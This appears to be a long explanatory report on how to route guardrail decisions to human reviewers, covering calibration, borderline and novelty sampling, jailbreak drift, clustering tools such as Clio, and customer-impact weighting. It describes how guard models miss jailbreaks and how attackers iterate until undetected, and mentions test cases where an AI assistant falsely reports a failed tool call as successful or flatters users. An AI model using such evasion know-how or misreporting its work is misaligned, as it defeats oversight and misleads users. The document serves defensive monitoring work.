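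*On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested nine guard models on 12 datasets and measured their expected calibration error. This is the average gap between a model's confidence and the share of its predictions that were correct, calculated by grouping predictions with similar confidence. The lowest average error was 14.4% for classifying prompts and 11.4% for classifying responses. Several models made most of their predictions with over 90% confidence. On a set of jailbreak prompts, the guard model WildGuard had an F1 score of 92.8% but a calibration error of 34.9%.

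Newer models haven't clearly solved this. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports that Qwen3Guard classifies well but has a much higher calibration error than LLaDA-Guard, the model the paper introduces. Qwen3Guard also made more errors with confidence above 90%.

A poorly calibrated guardrail can still produce a useful review order, though. If nearly all of its scores are below 0.1 or above 0.9, a fixed review band from 0.3 to 0.7 will catch few errors, but ranking every item by confidence, starting with the least confident, may still put the errors near the front of the queue.

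*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested the two properties separately. The benchmark contains about 200 items from each of seven safety datasets, half of them harmful, and a model decides whether to flag each one. Hu then sent the lowest-confidence half of the items to review and measured the error rate on the rest. For all six general-purpose language models, this error rate was 7 to 14 percentage points lower than with random review. For Gemma-2-9B, it fell from 17.3% to 8.4%.

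OLMo-2-7B did much worse. It had the lowest calibration error of the five models in Hu's main ranking, but 24.7% of its remaining decisions were wrong after the least confident half had gone to review. A company that chose a guardrail by its calibration error could end up with one whose mistakes are hard to find.

Temperature scaling is a common fix for overconfident scores. It converts each probability to log-odds, divides by a fixed number and converts back. With a divisor of 3, a score of 0.9 becomes about 0.68. In Hu's tests, temperature scaling reduced calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6. It did not change how items ranked by confidence, so the same half would have gone to review.

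That holds when confidence is measured as distance from 0.5. A guardrail that blocks at 0.7 would have blocked the request at a score of 0.9 but would allow it at 0.68. The company would have to move the threshold or accept different decisions, and different requests might then be closest to the threshold.

The same repair worked much less well for Liu and colleagues, lowering WildGuard's average calibration error on prompts only from 14.4% to 14.0%. This is probably partly because Hu fitted the divisor on half of the pooled items and tested it on the other half, while Liu and colleagues fitted it on one dataset and applied it to the others. A company whose traffic keeps changing is closer to Liu and colleagues' situation.

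Four dedicated guard models in Hu's benchmark raised fewer false alarms and were better calibrated than the general-purpose models on average, but their confidence was not always better at ranking errors. One of the four missed 34.5% of the harmful items, and another missed 50.2%.

### Borderline items as training data

Labels on borderline items can also improve later decisions, because they can be used to correct the classifier's decision boundary. Google uses this idea for ads that may break its safety policies, as Krause and Chang (2025) describe in *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels*.

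A language model first labels a large set of ads, using a written description of the content to find, such as clickbait. The team groups the ads labelled clickbait into clusters of similar ads, and does the same with the ads labelled benign. Where a clickbait cluster overlaps a benign one, the model may be confusing the two. From these overlaps, the team picks the pairs of ads that are most similar but have opposite labels, and sends them to experts. An invented example is the pair "You won't believe what this cream does" and "See what this cream does".

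The method finds borderline ads by pairing neighbouring ads that have opposite labels, so it doesn't need a calibrated score. If there are more pairs than the experts can judge, the team prefers those that represent a larger area of the data. It uses some of the expert labels to test the model and the rest to fine-tune it, then starts again with the improved model. The process stops when the model agrees with the experts as well as they agree with each other, or when it stops improving.

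Krause and Chang compared this with training on about 100,000 crowdsourced labels. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 when two labellers agree perfectly and 0 when they agree only as often as chance would produce.

| Model size and task | Agreement with experts after crowdsourced training | Agreement after training on boundary pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 billion parameters, easier task | 0.24 | 0.25 |
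| 1.8 billion parameters, harder task | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| 3.25 billion parameters, easier task | 0.36 | 0.56 |
| 3.25 billion parameters, harder task | 0.23 | 0.38 |

Both models needed only 250 to 450 examples to match or beat training on crowdsourced data, roughly 220 to 400 times fewer, but only the larger model agreed with the experts noticeably more. The 10,000-fold reduction in the title refers to larger production systems, for which Krause and Chang give no detailed results.

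The experiment also can't show how much of the gain came from choosing borderline pairs, because the new training set also differed in other ways. It had expert labels, and about 40% of its examples were violations, compared with about 5% in the crowdsourced set. The crowdsourced labels often differed from the experts' labels, with a kappa of 0.59 on the easier task and 0.41 on the harder one. A fairer test would also have had the experts label a few hundred randomly chosen ads. The team measured agreement on ads that the same process had selected, so the figures describe difficult ads better than typical ones.

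Choosing only by uncertainty can waste a batch of labels on near-copies. If 400 of the day's 500 most uncertain requests are rewordings of one jailbreak, labeling the last 390 will improve the classifier little. *Batch Active Learning at Scale* (Citovsky, DeSalvo and colleagues, 2021) introduced a method called Cluster-Margin that addresses this. It groups similar items into clusters in advance, then picks out a large set of items with small margins. The margin is the difference between a classifier's probabilities for its two most likely labels, so a small margin means high uncertainty. The method then takes these items from their clusters in turn, starting with the smallest cluster, until the batch is full. The repeated jailbreak gets some places in the batch, but it can't fill the batch while other clusters still have items left.

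In *Introducing GIST*, Google researchers Zadimoghaddam and Fahrbach (2026) present an algorithm for choosing a subset that balances variety and usefulness, with a mathematical guarantee on the subset's quality.

### Errors that score far from the threshold

Of the hypothetical guardrail's 700 daily errors, 250 lie outside the middle band: the 200 attacks that score below 0.3 and the 50 harmless requests that it blocks. Reviewers who take all their items from the middle band will never see these errors. Andersen and Maalej accept this limit, and write that avoiding every misclassification would require people to check all the data.

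Confident errors can also follow a pattern. Kivlichan and colleagues warn that a classifier may learn to associate particular words or dialects with toxicity. It can then give high scores to comments from people who have reclaimed a slur or are arguing against abuse. Reviewing borderline comments won't correct those decisions, so these people will keep losing their posts.

For correcting today's decisions, reviewing the middle band is still far better than reviewing the low scores. If reviewers checked 500 requests a day, drawn at random from those below 0.3, they would see one attack every ten days on average. The objection is stronger when the company wants to know how well its guardrail works, because reviewing borderline requests reveals no more about low-scoring attacks than reviewing the highest-scoring requests does. A new kind of attack that reliably scored 0.02 could continue unnoticed.

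A separate model can find some of these errors. In *CorrectGuard*, Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (2026) trained models at Microsoft to estimate whether a guardrail's decision is correct. These models receive the input and the decision but not the guardrail's score, so they can rank a decision as doubtful even if the guardrail made it with high confidence. The researchers designed the system for services where people may not read customers' inputs.

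The method was tested with three guardrails and 13 datasets, each time on a dataset left out of the second model's training. The most accurate versions gave GPT-5.4 ten labelled examples. They found 62% to 67% of the wrong decisions by one guardrail, GPT-OSS-Safeguard, and 70% to 75% of the decisions they marked as wrong were in fact wrong.

Those numbers would probably be much worse on ordinary traffic. The guardrails were right only 58% to 69% of the time on these datasets, so there were many errors to find. If a second model checked the hypothetical guardrail and wrongly questioned 1% of its correct decisions, it would produce about 10,000 false alarms a day, compared with 700 real errors.

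The estimates were also poorly calibrated on unfamiliar data. Where the researchers could measure it, they differed from actual correctness by an average of at least 20 points. The ranking was more dependable, and Faulkner and colleagues recommend using it to send doubtful decisions to a stronger automated evaluator where privacy rules allow. The method worked much less well when even software had access only to a scrambled fingerprint of the input.

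### When the policy is unclear

Suppose a policy forbids "instructions for breaking into computer systems", and a user asks for help with a practice exercise from a security course. If half of the company's reviewers would call this a violation, the right score for the request is 0.5. A well-calibrated classifier will keep giving similar requests that score, so a queue ranked by p(1 − p) will keep putting them first.

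Reviewing borderline items first would score well on review efficiency, because about half of the verdicts would overturn the automatic decision and each would count as a corrected error. But a different reviewer might have left the same decision alone. The metric assumes that the moderator is always right, which is least realistic for the borderline items that this rule selects.

Even Google's experts disagreed about some of the ads they judged. Their agreement with each other was high, with an average kappa of 0.81 on the easier task and 0.78 on the harder one. Krause and Chang built their process without assuming that every ad has a correct label.

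This objection is a reason to limit reviews of such items, but the first few are still useful because they reveal the gap in the policy. A company could look for items that several copies of its classifier all give a middling score, and have two people independently review a handful of them. If the reviewers disagree, the items should go to whoever writes the policy, because adding one sentence about course exercises to the policy would settle more of these requests than another hundred labels.

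## The case for reviewing what looks new

Under harm-first or borderline-first review, a person will probably never see an attack that the classifier scores at 0.02. New-looking items are worth reviewing because such attacks can be the most harmful misses. A jailbreak that scores 0.69 may stop working when the attacker changes a few words, but one that scores 0.02 will keep working, and the attacker can share it while the company has no sign that anything is wrong.

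A novelty score measures how much a request differs from past items, so it can be high even when the classifier's harm score is low. Using novelty to choose what people review relies on the assumption that classifiers make many of their confident mistakes on material unlike their training data.

### Confident mistakes come in groups

*Beat the Machine* (Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost, 2011) distinguishes known unknowns, which are items a classifier is unsure about, from unknown unknowns, which are items it gets wrong with high confidence. Uncertainty sampling selects known unknowns, so it steers reviewers away from the confident mistakes.

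These mistakes aren't unusual. When Andersen and Maalej tested three classifiers on Wikipedia comments, the wrong labels had an average confidence of between 83% and 89%. Correct labels had higher average confidence, which is why ranking by uncertainty worked, but many of the errors had scores far from the middle of the range.

Because random review finds so few confident mistakes, Attenberg and colleagues tried paying people to look for them. Workers submitted web pages they thought a hate speech classifier would get wrong, and earned up to 50 cents for each one it did, with higher payments for more confident mistakes. The classifier was wrong about 27% of the submissions, compared with 9% of a sample spread evenly across its range of scores. In a quarter of the errors workers found, it had labeled the page harmless with 100% confidence.

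The workers could search the whole web, so the 27% doesn't predict what reviewers would find in a company's traffic. The pattern in the errors is more useful for choosing what to review. A new model trained on the workers' finds learned to classify them well, which suggests that they weren't just isolated oddities. The same model did badly on the errors from the evenly spread sample. If confident mistakes come in groups, finding one can lead reviewers to the others.

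Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2016), in *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World*, turned this idea into a search procedure. In one test, they trained a classifier on pictures of black dogs and of cats that weren't black. A classifier can separate those by colour alone, and will then confidently call a white dog a cat. The search has four steps:

1. Collect the items that the classifier has confidently put in the class where mistakes are costly. For a guardrail, these would be the requests it confidently treats as harmless.
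2. Divide them into groups with similar features and similar confidence.
3. Have a reviewer check one random item from each group.
4. Keep choosing the group with the highest value of (average yield so far + margin for uncertainty), and check another random item from it.

The yield of a review is 1 if it finds a mistake and 0 otherwise, minus a penalty for the reviewer's time. The margin is large for groups with few labels, as with Meta's bandit. The algorithm also gives a group's earlier results less weight as reviewers use up its items.

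On the pictures, the search picked many items for review from groups of white chihuahuas and brown dogs, and fewer from white cats, which the classifier had seen in training. It did better than reviewing random items or the least confident ones. It also did better than two methods that picked the pictures least similar to the training data, even though only those methods had access to that data. This is a point against ranking by novelty alone, because similarity to a mistake reviewers had already found was a better guide than dissimilarity to the training data.

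The procedure can get stuck on one kind of mistake, though. Bansal and Weld (2018), in *A Coverage-Based Utility Model for Identifying Unknown Unknowns*, object that it earns as much for a near-copy of a known error as for the first example of a new one. In their test on cat and dog pictures, the best policy under that reward found errors that looked very much alike, mostly tabby cats near a cage. They replaced the reward with

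utility = sum over all items of (classifier's confidence × similarity to the nearest known error)

A second misclassified tabby adds much less to this sum than an error in an unexplored region, because the tabby's neighbours already have a known error close by. On four datasets, choosing items this way outperformed the bandit approach.

A guardrail is harder to search. Lakkaraju and colleagues could review 20% of the items, whereas the hypothetical guardrail has 998,000 low-scoring requests a day and 500 reviews. If the company divided those requests into 500 equal groups, it could review only one of the roughly 2,000 requests in each group. It needs to narrow the search before reviewers start, and a novelty score can do that.

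### Distance from past items

One way to measure novelty is to convert each request into an embedding, a list of numbers that a language model produces so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The simplest novelty score is the distance from a new request's embedding to the nearest embedding from past traffic.

Ordinary traffic varies more in some directions than in others, so a raw distance can be misleading. The Mahalanobis distance adjusts for this:

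novelty(x) = √[(x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)]

Here x is the new embedding, μ is the average of past embeddings, and Σ is their covariance matrix, which records how much each coordinate varies and how the coordinates vary together. If each embedding were a single number, this would be the distance from the average in standard deviations. A difference of 2 would then count as 0.5 if the standard deviation were 4, and as 4 if it were 0.5.

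Another score uses perplexity, which measures how badly a language model predicts a text. A request containing a string of random characters would have high perplexity.

*Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) tests whether scores like these help a guard model. "Out-of-distribution" means unlike the training data. Existing guard models have been trained on so many known attacks that it is hard to find one they haven't seen, so the researchers trained their own guard model and left seven kinds of failure out of its training data. In one of the seven, an AI assistant tries to use a software tool and fails, but tells the user that it worked. In the training data, tool use had always succeeded and been labeled "safe", and the guard model labeled this false claim safe too.

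Adding Mahalanobis distance and perplexity raised average recall from 39% to 45%, at thresholds that give a low false positive rate on familiar, safe conversations. This was a larger gain than using a guard model with 20 times as many parameters, but the combined system still missed 55% of the failures. The false positive rate also leaves out unfamiliar but harmless conversations, which are the ones a novelty score is most likely to flag.

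In three of the seven test sets, the user's request was ordinary and only the model's answer was unusual. One of these sets consisted of answers that were extremely flattering about the user's beliefs. A company that measures the novelty of requests alone would miss such cases.

*AdaptiveGuard* (2025) also updates the guardrail, using prompts flagged by its novelty score. The updating test used 992 prompts from ten types of jailbreak, all of which the detector had correctly flagged as unfamiliar. In live traffic, some of the flagged prompts would be harmless. If the guardrail learned to treat them all as attacks, it would start refusing people for asking something unusual, so it is still useful to have a reviewer label the prompts before the update.

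### New and fast-growing clusters

A distance score measures one request at a time. Clustering can reveal an attack in which each request looks ordinary but the number of requests rises suddenly. The software groups similar requests, then compares the groups with those from earlier weeks. A cluster with no earlier counterpart is new. For the others, the growth rate can serve as the novelty score. A cluster that goes from 40 requests a day to 400 has grown tenfold, though it is still only 0.04% of the hypothetical guardrail's traffic.

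Anthropic's system for this is *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024). A model first briefly describes an attribute of each conversation, such as what the user is asking for. The system converts these descriptions into embeddings and groups them with k-means, which assigns each item to the nearest of k centres. A model then writes a title and summary for each cluster and arranges the clusters in a hierarchy. Analysts see the clusters on a map, which they can colour by size, growth rate or safety classifier score. Processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

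Clio's ordinary version discards clusters that come from only a few accounts, to protect privacy. The version for safety work keeps them, and a few authorised staff can trace a cluster back to its accounts.

Clio's clearest success was finding a group of accounts that asked Claude for search engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's policy, so even a perfect classifier for single conversations would not have flagged them. Investigators concluded that the accounts were working together to abuse the service, and removed them. Clio also found many accounts using the same complicated prompt for sexual role-play, and several reselling access to Claude. Tamkin and colleagues write that a search for matching strings of text would have failed in several of these cases.

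Anthropic also used Clio when it expected trouble but didn't know what kind. In October 2024, it launched a model that could operate a computer. Staff ran Clio on conversations that used this ability, and used what they found to refine safeguards and act against some accounts. They ran Clio again before that year's US elections. Much of the activity they found was harmless, such as people asking how the political system works, but some clusters led to further investigation and account removals.

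Clio groups similar conversations, so it can't find extreme misuse that occurs in only one conversation. Its results also depend on which attribute the model extracts. Suppose fifty people put different questions into the same long jailbreak template. Grouping the conversations by topic might scatter them across fifty clusters, while grouping them by how the user framed the request would probably keep them together.

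More recently, Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. Its staff summarised each account's activity, then used patterns across the accounts to update its classifiers and other detectors. Because Anthropic had already caught these accounts, the analysis is better evidence that patterns can improve detectors than that they can reveal unknown attacks. Anthropic also gets leads from outside intelligence partners and open sources, according to its *Threat Intelligence* page.

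### Disagreement between detectors

The third way to find new attacks is to look for items where two detectors disagree. This works best when the detectors use different kinds of evidence, because copies of one classifier may share a blind spot and all give the same wrong answer with high confidence.

Tamkin and colleagues compared Anthropic's safety classifiers with a general-purpose model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which scored each conversation for concern from 1 to 5. They averaged the results within each cluster. The two methods mostly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71, so the researchers focused on the clusters where the results differed.

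If the concern score was high but the classifiers flagged little, they were probably missing something. For example, they often failed to flag translations of sexually explicit text, and they flagged only 31% of conversations in a cluster of unrestricted role-play on sensitive themes. Where the score was low but the classifiers flagged a lot, the flags included false positives on CV advice, security-related programming questions, and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters.

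The researchers treated the model's concern score as the correct answer, which the company couldn't safely do with a truly new attack. If the model also misses the harm, both detectors will give the conversation a low score, and a search for disagreements will miss it.

### How fast a fixed detector becomes outdated

The value of reviewing what looks new depends on how quickly attacks change. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) studied this with 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless queries, dated between February and December 2023. It divides a jailbreak into an exploit, the text meant to get past the model's safeguards, and a payload, the harmful request itself.

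About 3,000 of the jailbreaks came from JailbreakChat, a website where people posted exploits and voted on them. The researchers simulated its users by drawing ten exploits for each day, assuming that half the users would choose a popular exploit and half one that was gaining votes quickly. About 900 more came from forums and similar sites, after the researchers corrected many of the original labels. The harmless queries came from a public collection of real conversations with chatbots.

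A detector was trained on the first month of data and then left unchanged. Over the next nine months, the share of attacks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%, at a false positive rate of 0.1%. At that false positive rate, the hypothetical guardrail would raise about 1,000 false alarms a day, compared with 1,600 attacks.

The researchers then retrained the detector every week in two different ways. In one version, a person labelled every new prompt. In the other, the detector labelled the new prompts itself and trained on its own answers. These are the average miss rates:

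| Detector | Miss rate at 1% false positives | Miss rate at 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Trained once, on the first month | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| Retrained weekly on human labels | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Retrained weekly on its own labels | 0.2% | 0.3% |

The detector could learn from its own answers here because jailbreaks changed slowly. It still labelled a slightly altered exploit correctly, and learning from that example helped it recognise the next alteration.

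When the detector had only one week of initial training data, the method couldn't bring its false positive rate down to 0.1%. At 0.3%, the detector missed 2.7% of jailbreaks with weekly retraining. With monthly retraining it missed 4.4%, hardly better than the 4.5% it missed with no retraining.

Retraining the detector on only the half of each week's data it was least certain about also went badly. The retrained detector missed 2.2% of jailbreaks at a 1% false positive rate, slightly more than the detector trained once. The labels were the detector's own predictions on the prompts where it was most likely to be wrong. The result is therefore a reason not to let a classifier relabel its borderline cases without people, but it isn't evidence against having people review those cases.

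### Testing what a suspected jailbreak does

Because self-training depends on gradual change, Piet and colleagues built a second system, active monitoring, for sudden change. It evaluates a suspected jailbreak by its effect on a model, so it can detect attacks whose wording doesn't resemble that of any earlier attack.

The system discards every prompt whose answer a moderation tool classifies as harmless. For the rest, a language model separates the exploit from the payload. The system then combines the exploit with ten other harmful requests, each for a different type of harm, and sends the resulting prompts to a small model that normally refuses all ten requests. If the answers contain at least five types of harm, the system classifies the original prompt as a jailbreak. It counts types of harm because the model may ignore the new requests and keep answering the original one, in which case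 all ten answers contain the same type.

On the main dataset, active monitoring missed 4.1% of the jailbreaks that had produced a harmful answer, at a false positive rate of 1%. It missed 18.5% of all attempts, including the unsuccessful ones. The retrained detector missed only 0.2% of these familiar attacks at the same false positive rate.

But active monitoring did better than the retrained detector on two automated attack methods that were absent from the dataset, AutoDAN and GCG. Among prompts that got a harmful answer, active monitoring missed 49% of the AutoDAN attacks and 21% of the GCG attacks, while the retrained detector missed 90% and 86%. This test contained only attacks, so it did not measure false positives.

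Using both systems together on the main dataset reduced the miss rate from 0.2% to 0.1% but raised the false positive rate from 1% to 1.1%. Piet and colleagues suggest using active monitoring to bring possible new threats to analysts, who could add confirmed examples to the detector's training set.

Real attacks may change faster than these did. The researchers included only jailbreaks written by people, and left out attacks spread over several messages or written for one particular request. The JailbreakChat part of the data contains only 76 different exploits, so many of them reached the detector repeatedly with new payloads.

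They also assumed that attackers don't know about the detector and don't try to get around it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that persistent attackers continuously test its safeguards. It describes a suspected Russian espionage group whose AI agents checked whether security products detected its malware, then rebuilt the malware until it went undetected. Attackers could use the same method against a guardrail. Weekly retraining would then probably be too slow, and the detector's labels would be least reliable on the attacks designed to fool it.

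### What 500 reviews would find

Suppose 200 attacks score below 0.3 each day, and 100 of them belong to one new attack family. A novelty filter picks 5,000 requests from this low band, including 80 of the family's attacks. Reviewers who check 500 of the 5,000 at random will find about 8 of those attacks (500 × 80 / 5,000). Without the filter, reviewers who check 500 random requests from the low band would find about 0.1 attacks of any kind.

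Eight attacks is still far fewer than the 225 that the same reviews would find in the middle band. But if those eight examples are enough to write a rule that catches 90 of the family's 100 daily attacks, the guardrail will block about 2,700 more attacks over the next 30 days, provided the attackers don't adapt. How much of the review budget should go to detections that look new depends on what the other reviews would achieve.

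The hypothetical filter also performs rather well, catching 80% of the new family while flagging only about 0.5% of harmless requests in the low band. If it flagged 10,000 requests, 45 of them attacks from the new family, 500 reviews would find about two of those attacks. A reviewer might still recognise the technique from two examples, but could easily dismiss them as unrelated.

### Most new things are harmless

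Suppose the company launches its service in Kenya and starts getting 20,000 requests a day in Swahili, nearly all of them far from anything in past traffic. If the filter takes the 5,000 most distant requests, they could all be in Swahili, and reviewers would see none of the new attack family. A new product feature or a large new customer could have the same effect. Feng and colleagues included 500 safe conversations translated into Swahili in their benchmark to measure this kind of false alarm.

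One reply is to review new-looking items only when there is also some evidence of harm. That evidence has to come from something other than the classifier that gave them a low score. Suppose a company ranks requests by novelty multiplied by the classifier's score. A new attack with a novelty of 0.9 and a score of 0.02 gets 0.018, while a familiar borderline request with a novelty of 0.1 and a score of 0.5 gets 0.05, so the new attack is back near the end of the queue.

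Checking the model's answer works better, because a harmful answer is evidence even when the request looked innocent. Active monitoring begins with this check. But strictly requiring evidence of harm would have excluded the search engine accounts that Clio found, because each conversation was acceptable on its own. A company would probably want to add a cluster to the review queue for unusual growth alone, at least occasionally.

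The other reply is to review one item per cluster. If the Swahili requests form a single cluster, they take up one review instead of hundreds. This also helps catch small attack families. Suppose only 5 of the 5,000 filtered requests belong to a second new family. Reviewing 500 requests at random would have about a 41% chance of including at least one of them. If the five form their own cluster, and there are no more than 500 clusters, reviewing one item per cluster is certain to include one.

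Real clusters can mix attacks with harmless requests. If half of a cluster's requests are attacks, one random review will miss the problem half the time, and two will miss it about a quarter of the time. It is therefore worth reviewing more than one request from large or fast-growing clusters.

Feng and colleagues suggest adding harmless anomalies to the training data so that they stop looking new. This would clear the Swahili requests from the queue after a few days. But if a reviewer checks one harmless request and the software labels the other 19,999 as safe, the classifier will also learn that any attacks among them are safe. It would be better to update the novelty score with the whole cluster, so that Swahili no longer looks unusual, but label as safe only the requests that someone has checked.

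## The case for weighting review by customer impact

Once Swahili requests no longer look unusual, a novelty filter will stop sending them to reviewers, even if the guardrail still blocks some by mistake. Suppose one of the new customers in Kenya is a pharmacy chain whose chatbot answers questions about medicines. The chain sends 400 requests a day, and the guardrail wrongly blocks 40 of them, out of 50 wrongful blocks a day across all customers. The guardrail wrongly blocks only 0.005% of all requests but a tenth of the chain's, and some of those may ask how much of a painkiller is safe for a child.

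A vendor that weights review by customer impact would review those 40 blocks early. Errors matter because they affect particular people and businesses, and an average over all traffic can hide a customer for whom the guardrail barely works.

Live traffic also contains failures that nobody thought to test for. For example, Anthropic's classifiers flagged the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters, which few people would have included in a test set. A guardrail may also do worse when a customer uses it for something new. Kivlichan and colleagues' classifier did much worse on news comments than on Wikipedia comments like those in its training data.

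### What each kind of customer signal can reveal

Vendors learn about errors from customers in four main ways:

| Signal | Error it can reveal | Errors it hides |
|---|---|---|
| The guardrail flags a request in a customer's traffic | A wrongful block, once a reviewer checks it | Attacks that the guardrail didn't flag |
| A customer reports a wrongful block | A wrongful block | Wrongful blocks that the customer didn't notice, and all missed attacks |
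| A customer reports a missed attack | A missed attack | Misses that did no visible damage, and all wrongful blocks |
| An end user appeals | A wrongful block or ban | Mistakes against people who didn't appeal, and all missed attacks |

Customers will probably report wrongful blocks much more often than missed attacks, because a wrongful block stops them from doing what they were trying to do, while a successful attacker has good reason to keep quiet. If a vendor reviewed only complaints and adjusted its guardrail after each one, most of the adjustments would make the guardrail more permissive.

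Appeals are a poor guide to how errors are spread across customers. Suppose two customers each have 1,000 users who were wrongly refused an answer. If 10% of the first customer's users appeal and 1% of the second's do, the vendor gets 100 appeals from one and 10 from the other for the same number of errors. The pharmacy's users may not know that another company's software blocked their question, so they would complain to the pharmacy, if at all.

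A low number of appeals doesn't show that a system makes few mistakes, because some people can't appeal. Meta set up the Oversight Board to review its moderation decisions, but in May and June 2022 users couldn't take about a third of the content in one Meta review programme to the Board, according to the Board's *Policy advisory opinion on Meta’s cross-check program*. An appeal is still a good reason to review a particular case, because the person appealing may supply context that the classifier didn't have.

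### Ways to measure impact

Suppose the guardrail's 50 wrongful blocks a day fall into three patterns, with disruption scored from 1 to 10:

| What the guardrail wrongly blocks | Requests a day | Customers affected | Disruption | Total contract value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about medicine doses | 40 | 1 | 8 | $20,000 |
| Programming questions about how to "kill" a process | 8 | 6 | 2 | $300,000 |
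| Summaries of crime novels | 2 | 1 | 2 | $5 million |

The medicine questions rank first by requests affected or by disruption, the programming questions rank first by number of customers, and the crime novels rank first by contract value.

Requests are easy to count, but the count can mislead because one user who retries a blocked question twenty times looks like twenty users. The vendor also doesn't know which blocks are wrong until someone reviews them, so at first it can count only detections or complaints.

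Someone has to judge how disruptive a problem is for the customer, much as harm-first review uses scores for severity. The customer usually knows best how much a block disrupts its work, but it also has a reason to call every problem urgent.

The number of customers affected is useful mainly as a clue to the cause. If six unrelated customers have the same problem, the fault is probably in the general classifier, and fixing it would help customers who haven't complained. A problem at only one customer could come from something specific to that customer, such as an unusual product or policy.

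Contract value measures what the vendor stands to lose, which can be very different from the harm a mistake does to people. Large customers also tend to send more requests, so a formula that multiplies requests by contract value counts a customer's size twice. Reviewers could then get to the pharmacy chain only after a publisher with two blocked summaries.

### When one customer sends most of the detections

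Even if the vendor ignores contract value, a large customer can take up nearly all of the reviewers' time. Suppose three customers send 10,000, 100 and 100 detections, and the vendor has 500 reviews to divide among them. If n is a customer's number of detections, a general rule is

customer's share of reviews = nᵃ ÷ (sum of nᵃ over all customers)

where a sets how much volume counts:

| Weighting | a | Largest customer's share | Reviews for the largest customer | Reviews for each small customer |
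|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 1 | 98% | 490 | 5 |
| Square root | 0.5 | 83% | 416 | 42 |
| Equal | 0 | 33% | 167 | 167 |

Equal weights can't be applied exactly in this example, because the two small customers have only 100 detections each. Reviewers could check all 200 and spend the remaining 300 reviews on the largest customer, which would raise its share of reviews to 60%.

Suppose the guardrail was wrong about 20 of one small customer's 100 detections. Five random reviews would miss all 20 mistakes about a third of the time, while 42 would almost always catch at least one. In exchange, the large customer would get 416 reviews instead of 490, which would widen the margin of error on its estimated error rate by less than a tenth.

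The best weighting depends on what the vendor wants to know. If it wants to estimate each customer's error rate, the variance of each estimate is roughly proportional to 1/m, where m is the number of reviews that customer gets. A vendor that gives each customer an importance w can then minimise the sum of w/m across customers. For a fixed total number of reviews, it does this by making m proportional to the square root of w. This assumes that the error rates are about equally hard to estimate and that every customer has enough detections to fill its share of reviews.

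If the vendor wants to estimate the total number of errors, w is n², because uncertainty about a customer's error rate matters more when the customer has more detections. The square root of n² is n, so proportional sampling is best. If the vendor wants to know every customer's error rate equally well, w is 1 for all of them and equal weights are best. If the vendor cares about each customer's error rate in proportion to that customer's traffic, w is n and square-root weights are best. OpenAI has also used square-root weights, though on metadata that it doesn't name.

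### When customers have different rules

A security firm may want a model to explain how a piece of malware hides from antivirus software so its staff can write defences against it, while a homework service for schools may forbid the same answer. A hospital may need frank answers about lethal doses that a children's game would never allow. If a reviewer marks a block at the security firm as wrong, that label may be correct for the firm but misleading for other customers.

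The vendor can prevent this by having reviewers check whether each blocked request breaks the vendor's general policy and whether it breaks this customer's policy. If the request breaks neither, the block was wrong for everyone, and the label can go into the general training data. If it breaks only the general policy, the vendor has to decide whether to give this customer an exception, while the classifier keeps blocking such requests for other customers. If it breaks only the customer's policy, the block was right for that customer, but the general classifier shouldn't learn from it.

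Keeping the two answers apart matters more when one customer dominates the sample. If the security firm is the largest of the three customers and its policy allows 80% of the requests that the guardrail blocked, proportional sampling would produce about 392 labels out of 500 that mark these requests as acceptable. A classifier trained on those labels without information on which customer each came from could easily start allowing malware-related requests at the school.

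Exceptions for particular customers can also become hard to control. Meta's "technical corrections" automatically stop enforcement against a particular account for a particular kind of violation. In its response to the Oversight Board, Meta said it uses them, for example, for reputable publishers whose frequent posting sets off the spam classifier. In 2022 Meta applied about a thousand of these corrections a day. Different teams had added corrections to the same accounts without coordinating, and together the corrections shielded some accounts from a wide range of enforcement.

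After the Board's opinion, Meta set clear criteria for technical corrections, and the list shrank by 55%, according to the Oversight Board's *Q2 2023 Transparency Report*. A guardrail vendor could have the same problem if its sales, support and engineering teams could each switch off a rule for a customer who complained. Keeping all the exceptions in one place, with a reason and an expiry date for each, would help.

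### Meta's extra review for selected accounts

Since 2013 Meta has run cross-check, a programme that gives some accounts extra human review. Meta usually removes an ordinary user's post, or covers it with a warning screen, if software or a reviewer decides that it breaks the rules. A post from an account on a cross-check list stays up while other reviewers look at it.

Meta justifies its cross-check programme by the impact of mistakes. A wrongful removal on a page with a large following affects the followers as well as the owner, according to Meta's *Reviewing high-impact content accurately via our cross-check system*. The cross-check lists also include journalists in conflict zones and human rights defenders, whose opponents may try to silence them by reporting their posts in large numbers. High-value advertisers are on the lists too, partly to protect Meta's revenue. In October 2021 the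 lists covered about 660,000 users and other entities, such as pages and groups.

The Oversight Board concluded in 2022 that the programme served business interests more directly than human rights. A business could qualify by bringing in a certain amount of spending or revenue. Meta also prioritised accounts partly by the seniority of the executive who would have to deal with the consequences of a mistake. It had a team to enrol eligible government officials, but no comprehensive system for finding the journalists and activists who needed protection. The United States and Canada had 9% of Facebook's monthly users but produced 42% of the content reviewed through the lists.

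Decisions were also slow. Meta took more than five days on average to decide about a listed account's post, about 12 days in the United States, and about 17 in Afghanistan and Syria. One post waited 222 days. In another case, a football star posted intimate images of someone without that person's consent, and the Board cites reporting that people viewed the video 56 million times before Meta removed it. Meta blamed a backlog for the delay. It did not disable the account, although that was the normal penalty.

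Cross-check's method of combining verdicts made violating posts more likely to stay up. A post could go through as many as five reviews, counting the first decision by software or a person, and the process ended as soon as any later reviewer found no violation. Suppose each reviewer is wrong 10% of the time, independently of the others. With two extra reviews, a violating post has a 19% chance of staying up (1 − 0.9²), while a harmless post has only a 1% chance of coming down (0.1²). With a majority vote of three reviewers, each kind of mistake would happen about 2.8% of the time.

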